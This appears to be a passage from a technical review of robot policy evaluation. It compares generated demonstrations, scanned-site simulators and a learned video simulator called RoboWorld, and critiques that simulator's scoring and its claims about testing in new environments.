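Sato and colleagues write that generated demonstrations end up above human teleoperation on both tasks, but the difference is only one success on each. It is fairer to conclude that 1,000 generated demonstrations worked about as well as 100 human ones for π0.5. Generation is still useful because making more demonstrations takes machine time instead of an operator's time. The fruit task needed 95 minutes of preparation before the first finished demonstration, compared with 36 for the block task, because its episodes were 2.7 times as long and the planner's success rate fell from 100% to 62%.

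Copying one site also narrows the test. A scan captures the clutter present on the day it was made, and a policy trained only on that scene may do badly after somebody rearranges the table. The copy is most useful as a baseline to vary, with ranges based on what changes at that site.

### Predicting the video instead

A learned video simulator is a world model, like SyncWorld in the first section, and needs no physics engine or scan. The policy chooses each movement from the images the model has just predicted.

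In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained such a network on DROID recordings. Errors in one predicted image carry over into the next, so they trained it on its own slightly wrong images as well as on recorded ones. To test eight policies, they gave the network the first images of real RoboArena trials and let each policy act for 30 seconds at a time. This produced 4,186 rollouts, or about 520 per policy, in roughly 100 hours of computing on an H100 graphics processor.

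The vision-language model GPT-4o scored the videos from 0 to 5. The average scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a Spearman correlation of 0.970 with RoboArena's leaderboard. When Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the videos instead, the Pearson correlation was 0.944. These results are very good for comparing policies, and much better than those Jain and colleagues obtained with Ctrl-World, an earlier video simulator in which objects often changed implausibly when the robot touched them.

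Part of RoboWorld's success comes from how it scores such errors. If an object disappears as the robot touches it, the policy gets 3 points, while a policy that approaches the object without touching it gets 2. This is reasonable for ranking policies, because the first one at least reached its target. When GPT-4o judged only success or failure, the Pearson correlation fell from 0.989 to 0.901. But once the object disappears, the simulation no longer shows what the robot would have done with it, so a policy that reaches well and then drops everything could score too high.

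RoboWorld also assumes that the simulated arm always moves exactly as commanded, since it calculates the joint readings by adding up the policy's velocity commands. If a real hand hits the table, the joints stop, but in RoboWorld the readings continue to change as though the hand had gone through the table. A worn joint has no effect for the same reason. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that keeping objects consistent during long contact remains difficult.

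Jeon and colleagues also used an image editor to put the starting scenes in places such as a mine tunnel, an operating theatre and a spacecraft. The policies' scores there had a correlation of 0.970 with the ordinary RoboArena leaderboard, which Jeon and colleagues take as a sign that the method could test policies before deployment in such places. The result doesn't support this, because nobody ran the policies in a real mine or spacecraft. The comparison shows only that the edited backgrounds hardly changed the ranking, and a simulator that ignored those backgrounds completely would match the leaderboard just as well.

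### Which factors can you still change separately?

| | Randomised simulator | Scanned site | RoboWorld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preparing a new site | Objects and rooms from a library | A short video and some manual work | Starting images from the robot's cameras |
| Moving only the camera | A setting | A setting, most reliable near the scanned views | No setting |
| Changing only the light | A setting | Difficult, because the discs store the scanned colours | An edited starting image |
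| Changing only friction | A setting | A setting | No setting |

With a video simulator, you can test a new camera position by photographing the site from there and using the photo as the starting image. But the network may also predict contact less accurately from an unfamiliar angle, so a drop in success could come from the policy or from the simulator. The cause is much clearer in a randomised simulator, which can keep its physics identical while the camera moves.

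Realistic combinations are easier to capture with photographs. A photo taken in the evening contains the dim light, the noise and any blur together, so nobody has to choose a range for each, although the network might remove the noise from later images. A PolaRiS scan made in the evening would reproduce the colour of the lamplight but probably not the noise or blur. Users move the camera slowly to avoid blur, and fitting the discs to many frames averages out much of the noise. To test the robot under evening conditions, researchers would have to add noise and blur after rendering, at the levels the robot's own cameras produce.
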